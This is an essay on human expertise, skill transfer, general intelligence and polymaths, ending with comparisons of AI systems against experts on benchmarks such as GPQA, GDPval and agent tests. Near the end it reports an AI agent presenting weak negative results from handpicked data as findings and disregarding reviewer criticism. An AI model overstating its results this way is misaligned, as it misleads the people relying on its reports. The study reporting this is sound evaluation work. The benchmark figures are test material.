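An expert can also spend years on a task without becoming good at it. Gary Klein had long admired the intuition of people such as firefighters, while Daniel Kahneman's career was spent documenting errors of judgement. When they wrote a paper together, they were surprised to find that they largely agreed about when to trust an expert. They would do so only if the environment contains regular signs of what is going on or what will happen next, and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

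Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. They could not at first explain how they knew, but interviewers identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in medical books. Professional stock pickers do not meet the first condition, because if public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price.

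Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he was infecting people.

Kahneman and Klein say that most professionals have "fractionated expertise", meaning they are skilled at some of their tasks but not at others. Auditors may be good at checking unpaid bills but worse at noticing signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. A financial analyst may be able to tell which company will sell more of its products but not whether its shares are underpriced. The analyst is likely to feel equally sure of both judgements, because people are bad at telling sound intuitions from unsound ones. An expert's domain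 is therefore narrower than her profession and includes only the tasks on which she has had a real chance to learn from her mistakes.

Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting, published in 2005, is the best-known example. As Kahneman and Klein describe it, he asked highly educated, experienced experts to forecast strategic and economic events and waited up to fifteen years to see what happened. Their long-term forecasts of political events were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. The experts were working in their own subject, but their extensive knowledge of politics did not help them with this task.

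Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible because history depends on too many accidents. They may be right, but a tie between experts and novices does not establish this, since there could be weak regularities that neither group knew how to use. Their own article describes a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared human judgement with simple statistical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, people did better in eight, and 65 showed no difference. Kahneman and Klein think the rules did better largely because they used weak clues consistently, which people find hard.

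### Training meant to improve everything

Even if skills rarely transfer on their own, it might be possible to train the mind in general. "Brain training" games are meant to do this, and supporters of music and chess lessons have made similar claims. To examine the evidence, Gobet and Sala combined 14 meta-analyses, each of which combined many experiments. These covered 332 samples and 21,968 people, who had trained with memory exercises, video games, music, chess or games involving physical exercise.

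Gobet and Sala found that people who practise one memory task do get better at similar ones, which is called near transfer. The average effect on dissimilar tasks, or far transfer, was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. But many of the experiments had compared trained people with people who did nothing, so the trained group may have done better partly because they expected to. When Gobet and Sala included only experiments in which the control group also did some activity, and corrected for the tendency to publish positive results, the effect was 0.00. The remaining differences between kinds of training were no larger than chance would produce, so there was no sign that one kind worked and the others did not. The evidence on chess came from only three samples.

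Other reviews are less negative. *Training Willpower* lists 16 meta-analyses of training in abilities such as self-control and working memory, of which ten found near transfer and four found far transfer. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, because this review counts improved self-control in a laboratory test after memory training as far transfer, even though both are abilities of the same general kind. *The effectiveness of serious games for training of attention and executive functions* reports that some games improved children's fluency in mathematics or their behaviour in class, while others did not. Some trained groups will do better by chance, so a few successes like these can be expected even if the true effect is zero.

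A more serious objection is that the training is too short. Gobet and Sala themselves describe the usual tasks as fairly brief, and a few weeks of exercises could easily fail to do what ten years of mathematics would. Studies of people with decades of practice, such as the chess masters of 1927, avoid this problem, but nobody randomly assigned those people to play chess. If masters scored higher on general tests, it might be because people with good general abilities are more likely to become masters. Long training may also have broad effects that these small comparisons missed. The meta-analyses are strong evidence against short courses that claim to improve thinking in general, but much weaker evidence about a whole education.

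### Analogies, reading and mathematics

People sometimes use an idea from one field in a very different one. In experiments from the early 1980s, the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had students read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads at once. The psychologists then asked them how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Most students did not make the connection on their own, but most did once the experimenters hinted that the story might help.

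The students could therefore apply the idea to medicine, and their main difficulty was noticing that it was relevant. Chunks explain this fairly well, because a tumour looks nothing like a fortress, so seeing one does not bring the other to mind. The result also suggests that far transfer may be more common at work than in the laboratory, because a colleague or a textbook can supply the hint.

Skill in reading and mathematics also carries much further than skill in chess. A person who can read can learn about law, cookery or engine repair from a book, and the same algebra is useful in physics and in finance. This is compatible with Thorndike and Woodworth's theory, since all these activities include reading or algebra. Someone who learns to read at 40 can study hundreds of new subjects, but she still has to study each one, so learning to read is not the same as strengthening the mind in general.

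Even people with a broad skill do not always use it, though. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky asked experts in research methods, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how many people they would include in various experiments. The experts relied on intuition and chose badly, although they knew how to calculate the answer. If people can overlook statistics in their own field, they presumably do so more often outside it.

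### An expert's breadth and adaptability

This research suggests that a grandmaster's training in chess adds little to what she can do outside chess. It doesn't suggest that experts have a narrower range of abilities than other adults. An expert has roughly the same range as other people with a similar education, and is far better than they are at a small number of tasks.

Most of these experiments provide little evidence about adaptability, because they measured how well people did on a new task straight away. Thorndike and Woodworth pointed out in 1901 that practice on one task might leave a person no better at another but able to improve at it faster. To test this, researchers would have to start experts and equally able non-experts on the same unfamiliar subject and follow both groups for months. A grandmaster who knows no Chinese might learn it faster than she would have without chess,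 though the results on brain training give no particular reason to expect this.

The studies contain good evidence that people can adapt. Faloon started with an ordinary memory and multiplied his digit span by eleven in the equivalent of six weeks' full-time work. Chess masters learned tens of thousands of patterns. But learning at this level is slow. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate of 10,000 hours to become a chess master, or ten years at 1,000 hours a year. Someone with a 45-year working life could reach a comparable standard in about four such domains, if learning one didn't speed up the next. Most skills take much less practice, so the same person could become reasonably good at far more of them.

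## Whether geniuses are general

Most geniuses are famous for their work in one field or a few closely related ones. Albert Einstein transformed physics, but his violin playing would not have made him famous. One could argue from this that human intelligence is narrow even at its best. If the cleverest people who ever lived excelled at only one or two things, great intelligence does not seem to make people broadly capable.

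The argument that geniuses have narrow abilities is based on their narrow achievements. But reaching the top of a field can take ten years or more, so hardly anyone has time to do it in more than a few. Suppose one woman could have become outstanding in any of fifty professions, and another only in physics. If both spend their careers in physics, their biographies will look much the same. We should therefore expect geniuses to have narrow achievements even if their abilities are broad.

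Geniuses would look narrow even with unlimited time, because achievements like theirs are so rare. Suppose two abilities have bell-shaped scores and correlate at 0.5. People four standard deviations above average in the first ability, a level about one person in 32,000 reaches, will on average be two standard deviations above average in the second, ahead of about 98 per cent of people. But only about one in a hundred of them will be as exceptional in the second as in the first. Anyone who counts only supreme achievements will conclude that the other 99 are narrow.

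### How to calculate g

Whether someone outstanding at one thing will also be good at others depends on how strongly different abilities correlate. Psychologists summarise these correlations with the g factor.

Suppose that many people take ten tests, and that every pair of tests correlates at 0.3. A psychologist first rescales each test so that its variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 1. The ten tests then have a total variance of 10. Next, she looks for the weighted sum of the ten scores that captures as much of this variance as possible, which statisticians call the first principal component. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise she could inflate the variance just by using bigger weights. All the correlations in this example are equal, so the weights are too, and the variance of the component is:

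1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7

The 1 is a test's correlation with itself, and the rest comes from its correlations with the other nine tests. The component therefore accounts for 3.7 / 10, or 37 per cent, of the total variance, and each of the nine other components accounts for 7 per cent. If the tests did not correlate, each of the ten components would account for 10 per cent.

In this example, a person's g is her average score on the ten tests, rescaled. It correlates at 0.61 (the square root of 0.37) with each test, so someone with a high g will probably do well on any one of them but may be mediocre at a few. Real tests correlate to different degrees, so some get more weight than others. Many psychologists prefer factor analysis, a related method that first sets aside the variance unique to each test. With that method, g would account for 30 per cent of the variance here instead of 37.

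Since g describes how people differ, it does not measure the breadth of a person's abilities. If everyone had the same test scores, there would be no g, but people could still do as many things as they can now.

### What could produce the correlations

The simplest explanation of g is that something about the brain, such as its speed or health, helps with every kind of test. Charles Spearman, the psychologist who introduced g, thought of it as a kind of mental energy.

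In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise without any general cause. On his account, the mind has many small, independent processes, and each test uses a sample of them. Suppose there are 1,000 processes and each test uses a random 300. Any two tests will share about 90 processes, since about 30 per cent of the 300 in one test will also be in the other. If a score is the sum of the strengths of the processes a test uses, the correlation between two tests is about 90 / 300 = 0.3.

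Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities correlate because they help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary learns more from books, for example, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. Even weak effects can produce a noticeable correlation. Suppose ten abilities start at unrelated levels, and each grows until it equals its starting level plus 6 per cent of the final level of each of the other nine. The final levels will correlate at about 0.3.

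All three explanations can account for the first component's 37 per cent, so calculating g cannot show which is right, for people or for AI systems. But they have different implications for geniuses. If g has a single cause, a great physicist has a lot of something that would also have helped her in law. If Thomson was right, her prospects in law depend on how many of her strongest processes lawyers use. If van der Maas is right, they also depend on what she learned while growing up, because abilities she neglected will have done less to strengthen the others.

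### General ability and chess skill

Better chess players tend to score only modestly higher on tests of general ability, which suggests that their skill does not come mainly from that ability. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants in total. The studies measured four broad abilities: solving unfamiliar problems, knowledge gained from experience, short-term memory and mental speed. These abilities had an average correlation of 0.24 with chess skill, so each accounted for about 6 per cent of the differences in skill on average. The correlation was higher for numerical ability (0.35) and lower for visuospatial ability (0.13), which one might expect to matter most on a chessboard.

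In six results from full IQ tests, the correlation between IQ and playing strength averaged only 0.10, which could be due to chance. The average was this low largely because of one group of elite players, in which the stronger players tended to have lower IQs. Without that group, the average was again 0.24.

The correlation between chess skill and solving unfamiliar problems was 0.32 among unranked players but only 0.14 among ranked ones. This fits Anders Ericsson's view that general ability matters most to beginners, and that experts come to rely on specialised knowledge instead. But all the adults in these studies were ranked and most of the children were not, so the difference may have more to do with age. The ranked players were also unusually close in strength, with a standard deviation of 148 rating points, compared with 200 for the rating system as a whole. This narrow range lowers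 the correlation, but it probably explains only a small part of the gap, because a standard correction raises the 0.14 only to about 0.19.

*Does Far Transfer Exist?* reports that chess players score on average about half a standard deviation above other people in overall cognitive ability. If the correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and general ability held at every level, players three standard deviations above the rest at chess would be only about 0.7 above them in general ability. Outstanding players are therefore probably above average in general ability, but by much less than in chess, so most are probably not geniuses at everything.

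General ability may matter more for how fast people learn. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* describes a study in which people with little or no musical experience learned a simple piano piece. A general intelligence factor, g, accounted for about 30 per cent of the differences in how quickly they learned, five times its share of the differences in chess skill. Learning one simple piece is much easier than mastering a profession, but if the result also holds for harder subjects, people with a high g are more adaptable than others, and many geniuses could have quickly learned fields they never tried.

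### The strengths of gifted twelve-year-olds

Some psychologists think that g is less important among highly able people. *Spearman's law of diminishing returns* (Blum and Holling, 2017) explains the hypothesis that mental tests correlate less with each other in groups of higher ability. If the ten tests in the example correlated at 0.2 among gifted people, the first component would account for 28 per cent of the variance instead of 37. Gifted people's abilities would then be more uneven than other people's, but could still all be above average.

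Researchers who test this hypothesis have to account for a selection effect. If they choose people for a high total score, anyone in the group who did poorly on one test must have made up for it on another. This lowers the correlations between test scores within the group, even if gifted people's abilities are related in the same way as everyone else's.

A better way to separate capacity from achievement is to test people before they specialise. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth gave the SAT, an American college entrance exam, to children under 13. Park (2007), in *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, tracked 2,409 of them, all in the top 1 per cent of ability for their age, for at least 25 years. He added each child's mathematical and verbal scores to get an overall level, and subtracted the verbal score from the mathematical one to get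 what he called the "tilt". These are the average scores of children who later reached various kinds of achievement:

| Later achievement | Mathematical score | Verbal score |
|---|---|---|
| Patent | 626 | 471 |
| Literary publication | 561 | 567 |
| Post at a top-50 US university, science or engineering | 697 | 534 |
| Post at a top-50 US university, humanities | 591 | 557 |
| Degree below a doctorate, science or engineering | 575 | 450 |
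| Degree below a doctorate, humanities | 551 | 497 |

Future inventors and future writers did not differ significantly in overall level but differed by 1.67 standard deviations in tilt. The children tended to succeed in the field that suited their stronger side.

Both groups were still strong in their weaker area, however, so their abilities were broader than their later careers would suggest. The future writers scored almost as well in mathematics as the children who later took science or engineering degrees, so many of them could probably have taken those degrees too. The future scientists at top universities had higher verbal scores than the children who later took humanities degrees.

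The test covered only two abilities, and being good at mathematics at 12 does not guarantee original work in it later. Fewer than 40 of the participants produced a literary work, and only 18 got a science or engineering post at a top university. Most were not geniuses by any usual standard, though one won a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. The results are good evidence that highly able people often specialise by choice, but they can't show that geniuses like Einstein do too.

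### Laureates' hobbies and earlier careers

Many eminent scientists have had serious interests outside science. To find out whether scientific geniuses are polymaths, Root-Bernstein, Allen and colleagues searched biographies, autobiographies and obituaries for artistic and craft hobbies (*Arts Foster Scientific Success*, 2008). According to Priceonomics, they found that Nobel laureates in the sciences were 2.85 times as likely as the average scientist to have such a hobby, members of Britain's Royal Society 1.9 times, and members of the US National Academy of Sciences 1.7 times.

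The comparison between laureates and ordinary scientists is rough. According to Inside Science, the figures for ordinary scientists came from a 1936 survey of a scientific society, and Robert Root-Bernstein himself warned that the data were collected at different times and by different methods. Part of the difference may also reflect how much people have written about laureates, since a full biography has room to mention hobbies such as painting.

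*Polymathy Among Nobel Laureates as a Creative Strategy* (Root-Bernstein and Root-Bernstein, 2022) counts laureates' lasting interests in seven areas, including crafts, performance, writing and sport. Among laureates in physics and medicine, those with interests in two or more areas outnumbered those with one by two to one. Among economists the ratio was nineteen to one. Laureates needed only interest in an activity, not skill, so someone who sailed and did carpentry at weekends could count as having interests in two areas. These figures suggest that laureates are often curious and energetic, but are little evidence of how they would have done in a second profession.

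Broad early training is more informative than a hobby because it takes time that an ambitious scientist could have spent on her main subject. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 top performers in science, music, sport and chess. They compared the very best with those just below them. In one dataset, these groups were 45 German Nobel laureates and 307 winners of the country's highest national science award.

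The laureates had studied or worked more in other disciplines and professions than the comparison group. The average difference in science was 0.58 standard deviations, enough to put a typical laureate ahead of about 72 per cent of that group. The laureates also took longer to get their first professorship. Chess showed a similar pattern, though in a comparison of only 24 players. Players who reached the world's top three in the past decade were on average 48 rating points stronger at their peak than those ranked fourth to tenth, but had been 62 points weaker at 14.

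Güllich and colleagues offer several hypotheses about why early breadth goes with later success. One is that varied learning makes people better at learning, which would be a kind of far transfer. Another is that people who try several fields are more likely to find one that suits them, in which case breadth would improve their choice of field without making their minds more general. The second hypothesis fits better with existing research, since evidence for far transfer is weak.

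It is also possible that early breadth does not help at all. Suppose that an early start in a discipline helps scientists to win national awards, but that great discoveries later in life depend only on talent. Among the winners of national awards, the late starters will then be more talented on average, since they won without that advantage. They will go on to win more Nobel Prizes, even though their varied experience did not help them. Güllich and colleagues reject two other statistical explanations, partly because early success is negatively related to later success at the very top. But selection of this kind could produce such a relation. Across the whole population, early success still strongly predicts later success. Athletes who reach international junior championships are about 49 times as likely as everyone else in their sport to reach the senior ones.

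### Two polymaths

Anyone who claims that genius is narrow has to explain the few people who have excelled in several fields. One is Herbert Simon, who co-invented the General Problem Solver (GPS) and studied chess masters with William Chase. He won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978, and the Root-Bernsteins list computer science, AI, psychology and philosophy among his other fields. Someone who thinks genius is narrow could reply that Simon had one subject, how people and machines make decisions and solve problems, which universities happen to divide among several departments.

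That reply does not work for the Norwegian Fridtjof Nansen (1861–1930). According to the Root-Bernsteins, he won a national cross-country skiing race twelve years in a row. He earned a doctorate in zoology, contributed to the new science of neurology and then turned to oceanography. He led expeditions across Greenland and into the Arctic, and for the Arctic he designed a ship that could drift with the ice. After the First World War he became a diplomat, helped to resettle half a million prisoners of war and hundreds of thousands of refugees, and introduced a passport for stateless people. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1922.

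Some of Nansen's achievements helped with others. He needed his skiing in the Arctic, and Norway gave him diplomatic posts partly because his expeditions had made him famous. It was also easier to reach the front of neurology when the science was new. But knowing how nerve cells connect doesn't help anyone persuade governments to admit refugees, so he must have learned several quite different skills to a high level. His example shows that a genius need not be narrow, but it doesn't show how common such people are.

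When Nansen was young, people strongly advised him to concentrate on just one of his "too many talents". If he had followed this advice, he might now look like a narrow genius. Many people with similar talents probably did follow such advice, and their biographies would not show what else they could have done.

### Geniuses who were wrong about other fields

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace. He later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Researchers who tested these claims did not find the effects, and Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science.

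In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) uses Pauling as an example of an "epistemic trespasser", someone who is competent in one field but passes judgement in another where they are not competent. Ballantyne argues that an expert needs enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence, and that success in a different field provides neither. Ballantyne cites Plato's account of Socrates meeting craftsmen who thought that being good at their crafts made them wise about the most important matters too.

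Experts can trespass without noticing, because many questions need evidence or skills from more than one field. Ballantyne calls these "hybridized questions". For example, a chemist may know a lot about how vitamin C reacts with other substances, but he needs clinical trials to find out whether it makes patients better. The more fields a question involves, the less likely any one person is to have mastered them all.

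Pauling's mistake is evidence that a genius can be a poor judge outside his field, as one would expect if skills mostly stay in their domain, but it is much weaker evidence that he could not have learned medicine. Ballantyne contrasts trespassers with the philosopher Al Mele, who heard neuroscientists and psychologists claim that free will was an illusion and learned enough of the science to work out what it meant for the philosophical debate. Ballantyne thinks that few philosophers or scientists who study free will have made the same effort, which suggests that trespassers often lack diligence and humility.

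Pauling's reaction to the trials is harder to excuse, because by then he had heard from people who knew more. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that outsiders with the relevant evidence and skills may trust their own assessment more often than most philosophers have recognised. But outsiders must also know when to defer and to whom. Someone who doesn't know this may do worse outside his field than a less gifted person who asks for help, even if he could learn the new subject faster.

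Famous mistakes do not show how often geniuses are wrong outside their fields, because a laureate with strange medical views usually attracts more attention than one who is right about medicine or leaves it to doctors. To find out whether geniuses are worse judges of subjects outside their fields than other educated people are, researchers would have to compare both groups' answers to the same questions.

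## Human experts and AI systems compared

Few researchers have tested experts on the same kind of question inside and outside their own field. David Rein and his colleagues did so in 2023, when they built GPQA, a science test. They wanted to know how well people could check answers from an AI system that outperforms them. AI developers have since used the questions to compare their models with specialists.

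### Scientists inside and outside their subject

GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same subject tried to answer them, and so did equally well-trained people from other subjects, who could search the web freely and typically spent more than half an hour on a question. According to Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark*, a page of AI test results, the specialists got 65 per cent right (74 per cent after discounting mistakes that came to light later) and the outsiders got 34 per cent.

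Each question has four options, so blind guessing would give 25 per cent. If people guess whenever they don't know the answer, someone who knows a share k of the answers will score k + (1 − k)/4. On that assumption, the specialists knew about 53 per cent of the answers and the outsiders worked out only 12 per cent, even with the web. A doctorate in one science was apparently little help with another, which fits the evidence on far transfer. But half an hour is little time to learn a subject, and a chemist with two years to study physics might do far better. GPQA therefore tests breadth and level, but not adaptability.

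On GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 of the 448 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0 per cent according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and up to 96.3 per cent in the independent runs reported in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Artificial Analysis lists the specialists' score of 65 per cent alongside these results, but that score comes from a larger set of questions. Specialists scored 81.3 per cent on Diamond, according to the online catalogue labindex.

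Specialists did better on Diamond, usually called the hardest part of the test, than on the test as a whole. This is partly because Rein and his colleagues chose Diamond from questions that specialists tended to get right and outsiders tended to get wrong. A new group of specialists might therefore score lower than 81.3 per cent. Astra's lead is also hard to measure exactly, because some of the questions may be invalid. labindex cites an estimate of about 8 per cent by the research organisation Epoch AI. If that is right, differences between scores above about 92 per cent mean little.

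The human standard is a specialist answering questions in her own subject. Hardly anyone could meet it in all three subjects. If the full set were divided equally among them, a typical specialist would score about 44 per cent overall (65 per cent in her own subject and 34 per cent in each of the other two). Astra matches or beats specialists across all of Diamond, so it is broader than almost any scientist on questions of this kind.

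### Examinations too wide for one person

Humanity's Last Exam is much broader. Artificial Analysis describes it as 2,500 expert-vetted questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The organisers kept only questions that leading models got wrong at the time, so early scores were bound to be low. Astra now gets 57.2 per cent with tools, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gets 65.0 per cent.

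The test measures a system against many experts combined, each answering in her own field. Someone who knew one field perfectly and nothing else might score 2 or 3 per cent. Astra therefore has far more breadth than any individual, but would probably score well below the people who wrote the questions if each answered only her own.

FrontierMath tests one subject in more depth. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems in Tier 4, its hardest part, as small research projects with answers that a computer can check. Astra solved 97.6 per cent of the current version and Fable 5.1 solved 87.8 per cent. The implied comparison is with a research mathematician who has plenty of time and is working on problems close to her own speciality. Vellum, a software company, reports a warning from Epoch AI that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. This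 is a reason to be careful about Astra's exact score, but it can't account for Fable 5.1's, since Anthropic has no such access.

Astra has also worked on problems whose answers nobody knew. For more than a decade, the best proven result was that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 246. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240. OpenAI reports that Astra then helped to lower it to 186. The word "helped" leaves open how much people contributed, but a model that only repeated what it had read could not have done this.

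### Work judged against practitioners

Examination questions are short and have known answers, unlike much of what experts are paid to do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on paid work, using 1,320 tasks collected from 44 occupations. Practitioners with an average of 14 years' experience supplied each request, its accompanying files and their own finished work, such as a spreadsheet, slides or an engineering drawing. The tasks took an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other practitioners in the same occupation compared the human's work with a model's, without being told which was which.

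The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 per cent of the comparisons. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model whose work was as good as the experts' would score above 50 per cent. If a tenth of the comparisons were ties, it would score 55 per cent. By December 2025 the record was well above that, and *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) discusses a result of 70.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

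More recent GDPval results are harder to find. *LLM Benchmark Watch*, an automated news page, gives 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5, but the figure is uncertain because the page dates the model's release to August 2026, while labindex has a score for it from June. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra has no GDPval row. The company now uses GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer projects. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts GPT-6.2 Astra 6.2 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on this test, but that difference doesn't show how either model compares with people.

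GDPval compares a model's work on each task with that of one experienced practitioner. This is a high standard, which no single practitioner could meet in all 44 occupations. But Patwardhan and colleagues gave the models complete instructions and every file they needed, and left out tasks that depended on talking to other people, private data or extensive unwritten knowledge. When they supplied less context in a separate experiment, performance fell. Working out what a client wants can be a large part of a job, and GDPval mostly leaves this out, so GPT-5.2's result does not mean that it could do 71 per cent of the practitioners' jobs.

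Two expert human graders agreed on which piece of work was better only 71 per cent of the time. Graders may sometimes have recognised a model by its style, since OpenAI's models often used dashes and Grok's work occasionally mentioned Grok by name. Some of the models' losses were also easy to fix, as a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its own layouts and calculations raised its win rate by five percentage points.

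### Longer tasks and stricter marking

Other tests of professional work use agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on their own using ordinary software. For *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), more than 250 professionals helped develop over 1,000 tasks in 55 fields. When the test came out in June, mainstream systems fully completed an average of less than 1 per cent of the hardest tasks. OpenAI reports 59.3 per cent for Astra and 64.5 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

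These later scores are not comparable with the 1 per cent, which covers only the hardest tier. The 59 per cent may also not be the share of tasks Astra finished, since *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of such tests, lists both a pass rate and a score that gives credit for partly finished work. Systems are judged by the standard a professional would accept, and a system can fail a task that many professionals would also fail.

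Astra scored lower on AutomationBench, at 41.4 per cent, though its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 18.1 per cent. *ShellBench* (2026) describes the public part of the test as 600 business workflows across 47 simulated applications. The designers planted misleading records and added company rules that the agent must follow. A program checks whether everything ends in the right state. The test measures whether the result is correct and includes no comparison with humans.

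Strict marking of long tasks can make a fairly accurate system look poor. Suppose an agent gets each step right 96 per cent of the time, the same as Astra's score on GPQA Diamond. If one uncorrected mistake spoils a 20-step workflow, the agent will complete about 44 per cent of workflows (0.96²⁰). A human clerk with the same error rate would do just as badly if she never checked her work. This is only an illustration, since real mistakes are not independent and agents can notice and repair some of them.

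It also matters whether a system succeeds every time or only sometimes. *APEX-Agents* (2026) consists of 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and law, which professionals estimate would take them one to two hours on average. Researchers can score an agent by whether it succeeds at least once in eight attempts or in all eight. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt has a 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, but only a 1.7 per cent chance of succeeding all eight times. That agent is much more useful to someone who can check the results and keep the best than to someone who has to trust whatever it produces.

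Researchers also measure a model's reliability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Huxiu cites a drop from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50 to 80 per cent. These estimates are rough. METR (2026), which specialises in such measurements, warned that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on its choices of method. People are also less likely to succeed at longer tasks, so a fair comparison would need to measure how their success rate changes with task length.

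Huxiu also describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI system ran on its own. The system fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave without question, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. Many new shops with human owners lose money too, but most people who have run a business would know to keep track of the rent.

### Two research projects that failed review

AI agents have done well at research tasks with a score to improve, such as making a small language model train faster. Open-ended research is harder to test because no one knows the right answer in advance. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested it using two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave an agent each paper's central question and asked it to write its own paper. The researchers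 who wrote the original papers, and who had spent months on the same question, then graded the result.

The agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use for each paper, extra computing power for experiments and full access to the web. It did all the engineering without help. Even so, the original authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They complained of poorly chosen data, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence and unclear writing.

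The agent began with ideas much like those of the human researchers. It then tested them on small, handpicked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. It gave up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and they never accepted a paper in dozens of rounds. The agent added caveats and carried on in the same direction. It finished with hours to spare and less than half of the model budget spent, so lack of time or money does not explain the failure.

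The study compared the AI's papers with the work of researchers aiming at a top conference, a standard that many people with doctorates fail to meet. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both biases but consider the papers too poor for bias to have changed the verdict. They repeated the experiment on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, using the software OpenAI provides for it, and saw nearly all the same failures.

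Kirgis and colleagues mention an AI system that submitted three manuscripts to a conference workshop, one of which scored above the acceptance threshold. They give this little weight because workshop reviewers are often not experts on the question, and developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. But their own study covers only two models, both older than Astra. It is good evidence that the leading systems of mid-2026 could fail at research in a way that competent engineering concealed, but weak evidence about how often they fail or whether newer systems still do.

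### What the scores can be compared with

| Test | Result | Human yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Astra: 96.0% | A specialist in the question's subject (81.3%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Fable 5.1: 65.0%; Astra: 57.2% | Many experts together, each in her own field |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Astra: 97.6% | A research mathematician with plenty of time |
| GDPval | GPT-5.2: 70.9% wins or ties | One experienced practitioner for each task |
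| Agents' Last Exam | Astra: 59.3% | Work that a professional would accept |
| AutomationBench | Astra: 41.4% | None; the final result must be correct |
| Two NeurIPS questions | Opus 4.8: 2/6 and 1/6 | Researchers who had spent months on the question |

吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would count as AGI really arriving?"), concludes from scores like these that Astra can match or beat people when the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, but often fails in long, vague tasks like those in an office. The article compares the excitement over Astra with earlier excitement over Deep Blue, the quiz-playing program Watson and the Go program AlphaGo, all of which were narrow systems.

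The scores alone don't establish this. AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam also have answers that a program can check, so checkability doesn't separate them from FrontierMath. A score of 41 per cent on one test and 98 per cent on another may also mean only that one set of designers chose harder tasks. Showing that Astra is worse at office work than at mathematics, relative to people, would require giving both tests to people. GDPval did compare models with people on office work, and the models did well. The NeurIPS experiment supports 吴's conclusion better, since human researchers had answered the same questions to a much higher standard.

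The tests also leave out some abilities. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence, and found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several of the abilities they cover.

### The jagged frontier

People often call this unevenness the "jagged frontier", after *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). In this experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. In one group of tasks, the consultants thought of ideas for a shoe company's new product, analysed the market and wrote a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12 per cent more of these tasks, worked 25 per cent faster and received ratings about 40 per cent higher than those without it.

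In another task that looked no harder, consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet was misleading unless they noticed certain details in the notes. About 84 per cent of consultants without AI got the right answer, but those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to. The researchers called the boundary around the tasks AI can do well a jagged frontier, because tasks that seem equally difficult to people can fall on opposite sides of it.

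The researchers had looked for a task that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the experiment shows that such tasks existed but not how common they were. It also tested consultants using GPT-4, and some of the harm came from their trusting a plausible answer. Later models can probably do that task, but their abilities are still uneven. According to Huxiu, Google DeepMind thinks that today's leading models are better than most people at mathematics and remembering facts, but worse at learning from new experience, keeping track of long conversations and understanding social situations.

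Human experts also have uneven abilities. Some auditors, for example, check bills well but miss fraud. But employers are used to the pattern of human strengths and weaknesses and can allow for it.

### One factor behind many scores

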